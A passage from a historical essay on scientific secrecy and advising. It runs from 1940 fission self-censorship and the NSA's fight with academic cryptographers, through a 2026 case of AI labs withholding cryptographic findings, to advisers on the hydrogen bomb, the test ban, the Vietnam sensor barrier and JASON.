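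Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process. They had not seen its connection with fission, so they had no reason to keep it secret.

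Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, sat on a committee of the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. A group of physicists read the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish everything eventually, with the original dates and some praise for the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled publication on fission throughout the United States, a year and a half before the country entered the war.

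Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed cooperation only from the editors of one country's journals, and partly because the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier.

The physicists who began the secrecy did not control when it ended. The Army took over the bomb project in 1942, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret unless the government released it. Turner's paper finally appeared in 1946.

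### What the graphite secret cost Germany

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few, so graphite could serve as the moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to.

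In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves and concluded in January 1941 that it was too high. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never had enough. Weart argues that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published his own measurement.

The historian Mark Walker disputed this kind of account in his 1989 book on the German project. According to Walker, another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told German Army Ordnance that impurities such as boron had probably spoiled Bothe's result and that pure graphite would work. Officials decided that purifying graphite would cost too much when they could get heavy water from Norway. If so, the Germans rejected graphite because of the cost, and Bothe's error mattered much less.

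Walker's account weakens Weart's claim but does not refute it. An official who knew Fermi's number might well have made a different decision about paying for pure graphite. But a graphite reactor alone would not have given Germany a bomb, and in 1942 the army concluded that it could not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Withholding Turner's paper probably achieved less, because in July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, although he was thinking of neptunium rather than plutonium.

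Keeping the secret also hurt friendly countries. According to Weart, the British followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water and considered carbon an unlikely choice.

### What the silence told Flerov

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. The *Physical Review* published a short report of this in 1940. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he also noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb.

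The main part of the story is true. Flerov made the argument in letters at the time, including one to Stalin in April 1942, and David Holloway quotes from them in his 1994 history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Breit's committee had kept the details from Soviet readers, but the absence of published papers showed that there was something to hide.

Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British project since the autumn of 1941, with technical information that no one could have learned by noticing that papers were missing from journals. Stalin's government restarted uranium research in September 1942. Flerov may have helped persuade officials that the spies' reports were plausible, but they would probably have acted without him. Popular accounts are wrong to treat his letter as the start of the Soviet bomb project.

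### A security agency asks for silence

In 1939 scientists wanted secrecy and governments took little interest. By the mid-1970s the positions had reversed in cryptography, the study of codes. Academics wanted to publish their research, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted them to keep it secret.

In 1976 Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. They used no classified material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to an internal agency history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, had found the same basic ideas by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. The mathematicians could not have controlled the ideas, because people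 they could not silence found them independently within a few years.

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking the law on weapons exports, which also covered cryptography. If he was right, giving a talk to an audience that included foreigners could count as exporting arms. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, which he had not mentioned.

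Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. He explained that he had tried to avoid conflict with the agency, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid, since a list would have shown outsiders where to look. The lawyer thought publication was legal, though he could not rule out a prosecution under the export law. He said Stanford would defend Hellman, but "we can't go to jail for you". At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work while they stood beside him on the stage. He did this because a trial would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor, but nobody prosecuted him.

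Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, went to California to find out why anyone outside government wanted codes. The only other customers he knew of were drug dealers. The researchers told him that businesses would soon depend on computers and need to protect them. Inman still worried that foreign governments would adopt the new methods. He sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one.

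By then it was probably too late in any case. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had turned Diffie and Hellman's idea into a practical system, called RSA after their initials, and had received 7,000 requests for the report describing it.

The NSA had more success with research money. It was already reviewing cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation and had let through the Rivest grant that helped to produce RSA. According to the agency's own history, that proposal was too general for reviewers to spot "the threat". In 1979 the foundation forwarded an application from Adleman, and the NSA offered to fund the research itself. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his work. In 1980 NSA letters about proposals by Adleman and Rivest turned this into a public dispute, and Adleman eventually got his grant from the foundation. According to the NSA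 history, Inman also obtained a promise from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the agency.

### Voluntary review

Inman's compromise was prepublication review, in which authors show a paper to an agency before publication so that the agency can ask them to change or withhold it. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to work out the terms. Its members included Hellman, the NSA's chief lawyer, and George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on one of Davida's patent applications, then lifted the order after protests.

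In February 1981 the group recommended a trial in which authors would send manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA. The agency would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. Authors who disagreed could take the matter to a small advisory committee. Participation was voluntary, and authors could publish even if the agency objected.

Davida dissented, arguing that the restraints would damage research and leave private computer systems less secure, and that the agency had not shown it needed them. Others thought the system too weak to protect any secrets. An author who expected an objection could choose not to send the paper for review, so even a large number of reviewed papers would have been little evidence that the system caught the dangerous ones. Foreign researchers had no reason to take part. Cryptographers also circulate drafts and give talks long before publication,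 and Hellman predicted that researchers facing restrictions would "give 100 talks" before submitting anything.

Withholding a paper may fail if drafts have already circulated, as happened in 1989. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, had written a paper on new ciphers at Xerox. The company sent it to the NSA, which objected, and Xerox agreed not to publish it. But copies had already gone to reviewers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

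Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It failed to keep knowledge from foreign governments, but the harm was smaller than Inman had expected because foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt strong codes. Decades later, he said he would instead have asked how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

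Hellman has doubts too, even though he turned out to be right about computers. He recalled that at the height of the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and thought instead about the impact he could have. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, points out that researchers with a breakthrough are not neutral, because they want people to know about it. This is a fair objection to letting researchers decide whether to publish, but an agency whose job is to read other people's messages also has a stake in the decision.

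### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open American science. That January, Inman suggested extending prepublication review to fields such as computing and lasers. In August, under pressure from the Defense Department, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego.

The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to examine the problem. In its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel accepted that a great deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but found that very little of it came through universities and open publication, and much more through espionage and trade. The panel also thought that the United States stayed ahead mainly by doing research faster, and that secrecy would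 slow that research.

It recommended no restrictions on most university research and classification where secrecy was clearly necessary. For a small grey area in between, it allowed limited controls if all of these were true:

- The technology was developing fast, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
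- Sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other countries that had it kept it equally secure.

The last condition resembles Joliot's 1939 objection. By this standard, there was little point in restricting most cryptography research, because scientists abroad could do it too.

In September 1985 President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers "fundamental research", defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify work that national security requires it to control. Officials may not restrict unclassified, federally funded fundamental research unless a statute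 provides for it.

Universities could cite the directive when a sponsor wanted the right to veto a paper, and the administration of George W. Bush reaffirmed it after the attacks of September 2001. But it left the export laws in place, and the government can still classify a project. It also did nothing to help scientists who wanted to keep their own results from the armed forces, because it protected their freedom to publish, and anyone can use a published paper.

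### The unpublished discoveries of 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that artificial intelligence companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not name the systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, new codes designed to resist quantum computers.

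Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Britain had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). When reporters asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred them to the NSA.

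Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI answered part of this in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

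Anthropic had published different results on 30 November, about a theoretical attack on one family of the newer codes. It first showed them to the government and to outside cryptographers, who could then explain publicly why the attack did not threaten current systems. Outsiders could only guess about the secret findings.

On the day of the announcement, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined the agency's list of codes that operators should look for. It included common 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, but left out RSA and some larger curves. He concluded that someone had probably broken or seriously weakened the 256-bit curves using ordinary computers. The inference is reasonable but not certain. As Matishak and Martin note, the guidance does not say that anyone had broken the listed codes, and none of them was approved at the time for the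 government's most sensitive systems, so the list may partly repeat existing rules. Even so, the warning gave hostile code-breakers a good idea of where to start. The agencies could hardly have avoided this, because people need to know which codes to replace.

The companies also cannot count on others to stay silent. Two of them found weaknesses separately, and their statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break codes, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post based on two unnamed sources, adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. The pause may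 delay the next discovery in the United States, but it does not bind laboratories in China or academics.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and will not work. He also objects to how few people can speak. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access if they talked. Everyone else has to plan expensive upgrades from rumours, some contradictory. He would rather have independent experts be briefed and explain the problem in public.

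His other worry concerns the NSA itself, which protects American codes but also exploits weaknesses in other people's. According to the Reuters story, the agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI research on codes and give it a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. NSDD-189 would offer the companies little protection, since its ban on extra restrictions covers only federally funded research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not seem to want such protection. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

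The case for delay is good here, and better than in 1940, because engineers can replace a weak code before attackers learn to break it, whereas physicists could not make cities resistant to atomic bombs by waiting. If nobody else has found the same weaknesses, the companies have delayed some uses of their results. They have not kept the results from intelligence agencies, which may be the first to use them.

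Neither company has announced when it will publish. Both plan to move their own systems to the new codes by the middle of 2027, but federal agencies may still be using the old ones then, because an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives them until 2035 to switch. Even after 2035, publication could expose old secrets, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA.

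## Advising governments from inside

Scientific advisers, unlike scientists who withhold their results, give a government expert knowledge in the hope of having some say in how officials use it. Between 1945 and 1973, American advisers had one fairly good success, on nuclear testing, and several failures in which officials accepted the technical help and ignored the rest of the advice.

### The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

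In June 1945 James Franck, a refugee physicist with a Nobel Prize, chaired a committee of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the atomic bomb project. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. Franck took their report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so he left it with an aide.

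Stimson's advisers had already recommended using the bomb without warning. The physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had better access than Franck, then told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Szilard sent a petition through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. The Chicago scientists foresaw the arms race, but they could reach the president only through people committed to using the bomb.

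By 1949 Oppenheimer could object formally, as chairman of the General Advisory Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission. After the first Soviet atomic test that August, Teller and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In October the committee unanimously advised against the programme, because nobody yet knew how to make the weapon work and the effort would take resources from atomic bombs. Most members also thought that the United States should never build it, because it might become a "weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

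Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee, but the military chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior officials for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and ordered the work to go on. The committee's technical and moral opinions did not answer his question about the Russians.

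Oppenheimer dropped his objections to the hydrogen bomb in 1951, after Ulam and Teller found a workable design, which he later called "technically sweet". In 1954 officials included his earlier opposition among the charges at the hearing that cost him his security clearance. Later advisers knew this when they considered how openly to disagree.

### Eisenhower's scientists and the test ban

The best example of scientists influencing policy from inside government began with the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Until then, Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from Teller and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who both opposed a test ban. After the launch, he set up the President's Science Advisory Committee under James Killian, president of MIT. Killian could see the plans of the Defense Department, the commission and the CIA, and Eisenhower invited him to National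 Security Council meetings. The committee's members included Bethe, Rabi, George Kistiakowsky of Harvard and Jerome Wiesner of MIT.

According to Bridger, they used this access to recommend cancelling the Jupiter missile and, from 1958 onwards, to oppose large-scale missile defence. In 1960 Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky, by then his science adviser, to examine the military's first combined plan for nuclear war. Kistiakowsky reported that it would lead to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". This convinced Eisenhower, but he was about to leave office, and Kennedy inherited the plan.

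The committee wanted a ban on all nuclear test explosions. The main technical obstacle was that instruments could easily detect tests in the air but might mistake underground ones for earthquakes, which could have let the Soviet Union cheat. Bethe led a working group on the problem, and the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission started a research programme called VELA to improve detection. In 1958 Eisenhower agreed to stop testing while the two countries negotiated. The proposal for a limited pause came partly from Teller, who feared that Eisenhower would otherwise accept a complete ban.

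The talks collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and Soviet tests resumed in September 1961. Wiesner, now Kennedy's science adviser, kept pressing for a complete ban. American negotiators offered Khrushchev two draft treaties, and he accepted only the one that allowed underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963.

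Historians disagree about how much credit the advisers deserve, and Bridger reviews the dispute:

- Benjamin Greene thinks they mattered a great deal, because they showed Eisenhower that Teller and Strauss spoke for a small minority of scientists.
- Martha Smith-Norris doubts that Eisenhower seriously wanted an agreement for most of his presidency.
- Paul Rubinson blames the advisers for sticking to technical arguments, since any doubt about detection then helped Teller.
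- Vojtech Mastny thinks that neither side would make a treaty a priority until other Cold War disputes had eased.

Mastny is probably right about the timing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Public fear of radioactive fallout had also been growing since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But these pressures would have had less effect if the president had still been relying on Teller and Strauss. Over several years, under two presidents who wanted their advice, the advisers made a ban look respectable and practical.

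The scientists did not get the treaty they wanted. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended atmospheric testing by the countries that signed it, which spared people a lot of fallout, but the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground. The United States has carried out more nuclear tests since the treaty than before it.

### Sakharov and the Soviet tests

Andrei Sakharov had as much standing as any American adviser, because he had helped to design the first Soviet hydrogen bombs. In the late 1950s he calculated that radiation from each megaton exploded in the air would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would help the Americans and endanger the test-ban negotiations. Khrushchev replied at dinner, in front of everyone, that scientists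 should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work on a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded, which the Soviets tested in October.

In 1962 two Soviet laboratories planned to test very similar devices. Sakharov tried to get one of the tests cancelled because the extra fallout would hurt people for no military benefit. Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, refused. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, who referred the matter to a colleague, and the test went ahead. Sakharov writes in his memoirs that he put his face down on his desk and wept.

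Sakharov had more luck with a proposal that helped Khrushchev out of a difficulty. That summer his colleague Viktor Adamsky suggested reviving a proposed ban that left out underground tests, so that the two sides could stop arguing about inspections. Sakharov took the idea to Slavsky, who promised to pass it on, and the Soviet government accepted such a treaty a year later. Sakharov was proud of his part in this, but it is hard to know how large that part was, since Eisenhower had offered a similar ban in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister had offered one in 1961. At most, Sakharov helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a Western idea when they had their own reasons to want it.

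Sakharov had excellent access, but he failed whenever he asked Khrushchev to call off a nuclear test. A Soviet adviser had nobody else to turn to, whereas an American could go to Congress or the newspapers, at some personal risk.

### The summer study of 1966

The advisers who worked on the test ban liked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, because he wanted to rely less on nuclear weapons. He also wanted better ways to fight small wars, and many of the same scientists ended up helping with the war in Vietnam.

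By early 1966 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for a year to stop it sending soldiers and supplies south. In January Kistiakowsky wrote to urge President Johnson to scale down the war, and got a curt reply from an aide. He and other professors at Harvard and MIT then looked for a technical way to scale it down. McNamara was losing faith in the bombing too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had suggested a 160-mile barrier of mines, ditches and barbed wire across Vietnam and Laos. The military chiefs objected that it would need six or seven divisions and take up to four years.

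McNamara asked JASON, the group of academic physicists who advised the Pentagon, to study the idea with the professors from Harvard and MIT. They met that summer at a girls' school in Wellesley, Massachusetts. Some had doubts from the start. George Rathjens, who ran a weapons evaluation division at JASON's parent institute, wrote to Kistiakowsky that he felt like "an instrument for a policy with which I am very much in disagreement". He could not tell whether staying in his job was right or "just a rationalization for doing the easy thing". Kistiakowsky replied that he felt the same about the war, but knew of no obviously better alternative to the study.

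On 30 August the group told McNamara that the bombing had had no measurable effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the south. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy, its allies replaced what it lost, and its people repaired roads quickly. The scientists also saw no basis for predicting that any heavier bombing would work. A Senate committee later thought that the study had a powerful and perhaps decisive influence on McNamara, but Johnson continued the bombing.

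The scientists' alternative was a barrier in two parts, one against people on foot near the border between North and South Vietnam, and one against trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of supply roads through Laos. It would work as follows:

1. Aircraft would scatter small mines and sensors over the routes.
2. Sensors would pick up the sound of an engine, a voice or an exploding mine.
3. Patrol planes would relay the signals to a computer centre in Thailand.
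4. Staff there would work out where the target was and send aircraft to attack it.

*The Story Behind the McNamara Line* (Brush, 1996) lists the amounts the scientists thought the two parts would need for one year.

| Item | What it did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel mine | Wounded the foot or leg of anyone who stepped on it | 240 million |
| Button bomblet | Made a noise underfoot that sensors could hear | 300 million |
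| SADEYE cluster bomb | Scattered at least 600 bomblets, each packed with steel balls | 120,000 |
| Acoustic sensor | Listened for vehicles, people and bomblets | 19,200 |

The supplies and aircraft would cost about $800 million a year. Aircraft would drop 50,000 Gravel mines on every square kilometre of the strip meant to stop soldiers, and replace them every month. The scientists chose cluster bombs because the sensors could locate a target only roughly. The bombs had to cover a wide area, so they would also hit anyone else there.

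The scientists estimated that the system would detect nearly everything moving on the roads and trails and destroy about 30 per cent of it, which they hoped would be enough to make North Vietnam give up. The estimate assumed no countermeasures, although elsewhere in the report the scientists listed several that the North Vietnamese might try, including decoys and moving the sensors. Robert Ginsburgh, an officer on the National Security Council staff, complained that the scientists had judged the bombing much more strictly than their own barrier. He was defending the bombing, but the criticism is fair. The scientists wanted the barrier to work because they could see no other way to stop the bombing.

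### McNamara's promise and Kistiakowsky's resignation

McNamara approved the project in September at the Cape Cod summer house of Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT physicist. The scientists had recommended more study, but McNamara wanted to start at once. He put General Alfred Starbird in charge and asked Kistiakowsky to lead a committee of scientific advisers.

Kistiakowsky saw the danger and telephoned McNamara before accepting. He said he opposed the war and asked whether McNamara agreed that the barrier should make bombing North Vietnam unnecessary. McNamara assured him that if the barrier succeeded, he would try to use it to end the bombing. Relying on this assurance, Kistiakowsky then recruited other scientists.

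The promise was weak because it depended on the barrier working and committed McNamara only to trying, and the decision belonged to Johnson. The generals had never agreed to it. William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, suspected that some people hoped to replace the bombing with the barrier, and called this "completely unrealistic thinking". He welcomed new devices from scientists but did not want the scientists to help decide how to use them.

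During 1967 Kistiakowsky argued that the United States should reduce the bombing as soon as the barrier began to operate, even before anyone knew whether it worked. McNamara answered that nothing could change until the barrier had been shown to work militarily. By autumn most of the advisory committee were discussing resignation. Fredrik Zachariasen, a Caltech physicist, later reminded Kistiakowsky of having refused to help with something that would serve "merely as an additional escalatory step". Several members wanted to resign together, but Kistiakowsky thought each should decide alone.

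McNamara was by then leaving office. Kistiakowsky had regarded him as his only channel for advice on policy, and on 13 January 1968 he told the committee that he was resigning. He sent a careful letter about the war to around a hundred colleagues and got about seventy supportive replies and one angry one. Most of the other advisers stayed, at least for a while. When Johnson announced in March that he would not run again, they hoped the policy might change without their resignations.

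Kistiakowsky kept two other government advisory posts and did not publish his resignation letter, partly because he hoped to work for a presidential candidate. His resignation became public only when *Science* reported it in March. It ended his part in the barrier project but had no visible effect on the project itself. By then the project employed engineers from military laboratories and companies such as Texas Instruments, some of whom loved the work.

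The advisers who stayed in the White House had no more influence over the bombing. In spring 1968 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee again concluded that more bombing of North Vietnam would achieve little, and added six technical recommendations, such as better night sensors and guided bombs. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted all six but rejected the panel's reasoning and conclusions. Johnson said he did not really regard bombing as a matter of science.

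### Igloo White

The part of the barrier inside Vietnam was never finished. The Marines who had to build it disliked the idea, and North Vietnamese gunners shot at them while they worked. In January 1968 commanders sent the barrier's sensors to Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege, where they helped locate attackers. The Marine commander there thought his casualties would have almost doubled without them. Officers elsewhere soon wanted sensors for their own operations in South Vietnam.

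The part in Laos became Igloo White, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors. Some hung in trees by camouflaged parachutes, and others stuck in the ground and looked like weeds. Their batteries lasted only a few weeks. Planes circled day and night to relay the signals to Thailand, where two of the most powerful IBM computers available calculated the positions of truck convoys. Attack aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

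McNamara estimated the cost of the whole barrier at about $1 billion. Brush puts the scientists' plan higher, at $1.6 billion for research and development and $600 million for the command centre, plus the yearly supplies. In the spring of 1968 officials calculated that the system was costing more than $55,000 for each vehicle it destroyed or damaged. Bad weather was part of the problem, and almost half of the targets the sensors reported were never investigated.

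Whether the sensor system worked later is still in dispute. The Air Force claimed 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. The CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Senate staff pointed out that the 1970–71 total was much larger than the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. But the Air Force historian Eduard Mark found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. Even if the claims were correct, the published figures do not separate the trucks found by sensors from those found by pilots. The North Vietnamese also drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the sensors, and in 1972 their tanks came down the trail undetected.

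The number of trucks hardly matters for the scientists' purpose, which was to replace bombing with sensors. Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, but his reasons were the Tet Offensive and the hope of peace talks. The Air Force then moved much of its effort to the trail in Laos and used the sensors to find targets there. The scientists' advice to bomb less had no clear effect, but their sensors changed how the United States bombed and perhaps increased the bombing.

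### The protests in Europe and the members' defence

In 1971 newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, and the public learned what JASON had done. The following summer, several members travelled to Europe to lecture on physics. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) describes the protests they met. On 13 June activists at the Collège de France in Paris asked Murray Gell-Mann, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on particles, to explain his part in JASON. When he refused, they stopped him from lecturing. A summer school in Corsica closed a week early because Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, would not discuss the group. In September students and scientists occupied a lecture hall in Trieste where physicists had planned to celebrate Paul Dirac's seventieth birthday, and some protesters later fought with the police.

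Many of the protesters were physicists themselves. Marcello Cini of Rome and Jean-Pierre Vigier of France had investigated American weapons in Vietnam for an unofficial war crimes tribunal set up by Bertrand Russell, and had concluded that fragmentation bombs were useless against concrete and steel and mainly killed people. They thought it absurd for men who had recommended such bombs to lecture on particles as if the two activities were unrelated.

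JASON's members answered their critics in different ways. Marvin Goldberger, a former chairman, blamed the military for using the barrier alongside the bombing when he had meant it as a substitute. Edwin Salpeter, an astronomer who had resigned from the group in 1970, argued that advising had been worthwhile if it helped to avoid a nuclear war. Bethe pointed to the scientists' work on arms control. Drell complained that the critics were demanding "political and moral purification". Others were less sure, and one member told *Science* anonymously that they should have turned McNamara down in 1966 and said so publicly.

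Goldberger's defence is true but incomplete. McNamara and the generals did use the barrier in a way the scientists had not intended, but the scientists had proposed the cluster bombs themselves, and people would have died even if everything had gone to plan. A group of radical scientists at Berkeley also argued that JASON questioned the means of a war but never its aims. This is too harsh on Kistiakowsky, who constantly questioned the aims in private, although officials could take his technical advice and ignore those questions.

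Freeman Dyson had a better defence, because he had refused to work on the barrier. In 1966 he heard an official suggest that it might be good to "throw in a nuke now and then". Dyson and three other physicists, including Steven Weinberg, then wrote a study of what would happen if the United States used small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They left out morality because they thought officers would pay more attention to a military argument. They argued that enemy troops were too scattered and well hidden to make good targets, whereas American bases were excellent ones. If the Soviet Union gave North Vietnam about a hundred small nuclear weapons, these could practically wipe out the American force.

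Weinberg later admitted that he would not have joined the study unless he had expected it to reach this conclusion. The argument was still honest. Advisers who want to prevent an action may often do best by showing officials that it would hurt their own side.

Ienna and Turchetti report that JASON members presented this study as evidence that the group had kept nuclear weapons out of the war. Little evidence supports this claim. Johnson and McNamara already opposed using nuclear weapons, and when journalists asked McNamara about the study in 2002, he could not remember it. Dyson was more careful, saying that he did not know whether anyone had read it and claiming only that it might have helped people arguing against nuclear weapons if the question had ever come up.

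### Missile defence and the end of the committee

Advisers who lose an argument inside the government can take it to the public, as some did in the late 1960s. The President's Science Advisory Committee had warned for a decade that an enemy could defeat a missile defence system cheaply by sending decoys along with its warheads. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist on the committee, explained the problem in *Scientific American*. They also argued that such a system could upset deterrence between the superpowers.

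In 1969 President Nixon proposed a missile defense system called Safeguard. Garwin lobbied senators against it, and in 1970 all four former presidential science advisers testified against it in Congress, as did Bethe, Drell and Goldberger. Garwin also testified against Nixon's plan for a supersonic airliner, and revealed that the committee had reviewed the plan and disagreed with the president.

In August 1969 the Senate let the Safeguard missile defence system proceed by a single vote, and the Army later completed one site, so Bridger goes a little too far in crediting the scientists with turning Congress against it. But the vote would probably not have been so close without them, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner in 1971. On both projects the scientists had more effect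 by arguing in public than they had recently had in private, though senators listened to them partly because they had advised the government.

Some of their colleagues thought this was a betrayal. Killian believed advisers served the president and should resign if they could not support him, and he could not defend what Garwin had done. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's first science adviser, compared himself to a soldier who had to support the president's decision. They had a point, since a president who expects his advisers to testify against him will stop telling them things. But if advisers can never disagree in public, a president can use their reputations to win support for policies the advisers think are foolish.

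Nixon began to punish dissent almost immediately after taking office. In 1969 he withdrew an offer to Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist who opposed missile defence, to head the National Science Foundation. After scientists protested, he offered Long the post again, but Long refused. A year later Nixon dropped another candidate, George Hammond of Caltech, who had taken part in a protest against the invasion of Cambodia. John Baldeschwieler, a chemist who worked in the White House science office, recalled that officials sent reports back for rewriting if the president's preferred option was missing.

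In 1973 Nixon abolished the committee and the office. Bridger and others see this largely as a response to Garwin and his allies. Wiesner thought Nixon was merely acknowledging that he had not been listening. Three years later Congress created a new science office in the White House. By then the government was drawing more of its advisers from industry and the military laboratories, and fewer from the universities, where scientists risked less by offending a president.

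## Refusing the work, alone and together

George Kistiakowsky left the Vietnam barrier project quietly in 1968, and the project went on without him. Whether he failed depends on what he wanted. Some scientists refuse because they want no part in something they think is wrong, and they succeed as soon as they stop, whatever happens to the weapon. Others hope to deprive a programme of their skills, which works only if the programme can't easily replace them. Still others refuse in public so that colleagues, voters or legislators will think again, and they need an audience with the power to change something. Only the second and third kinds of refusal can amount to control in the sense used here, and only if they change what a government builds.

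### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British delegation. He feared that Germany would build a bomb and thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using it. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalls General Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Towards the end of 1944, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to go home.

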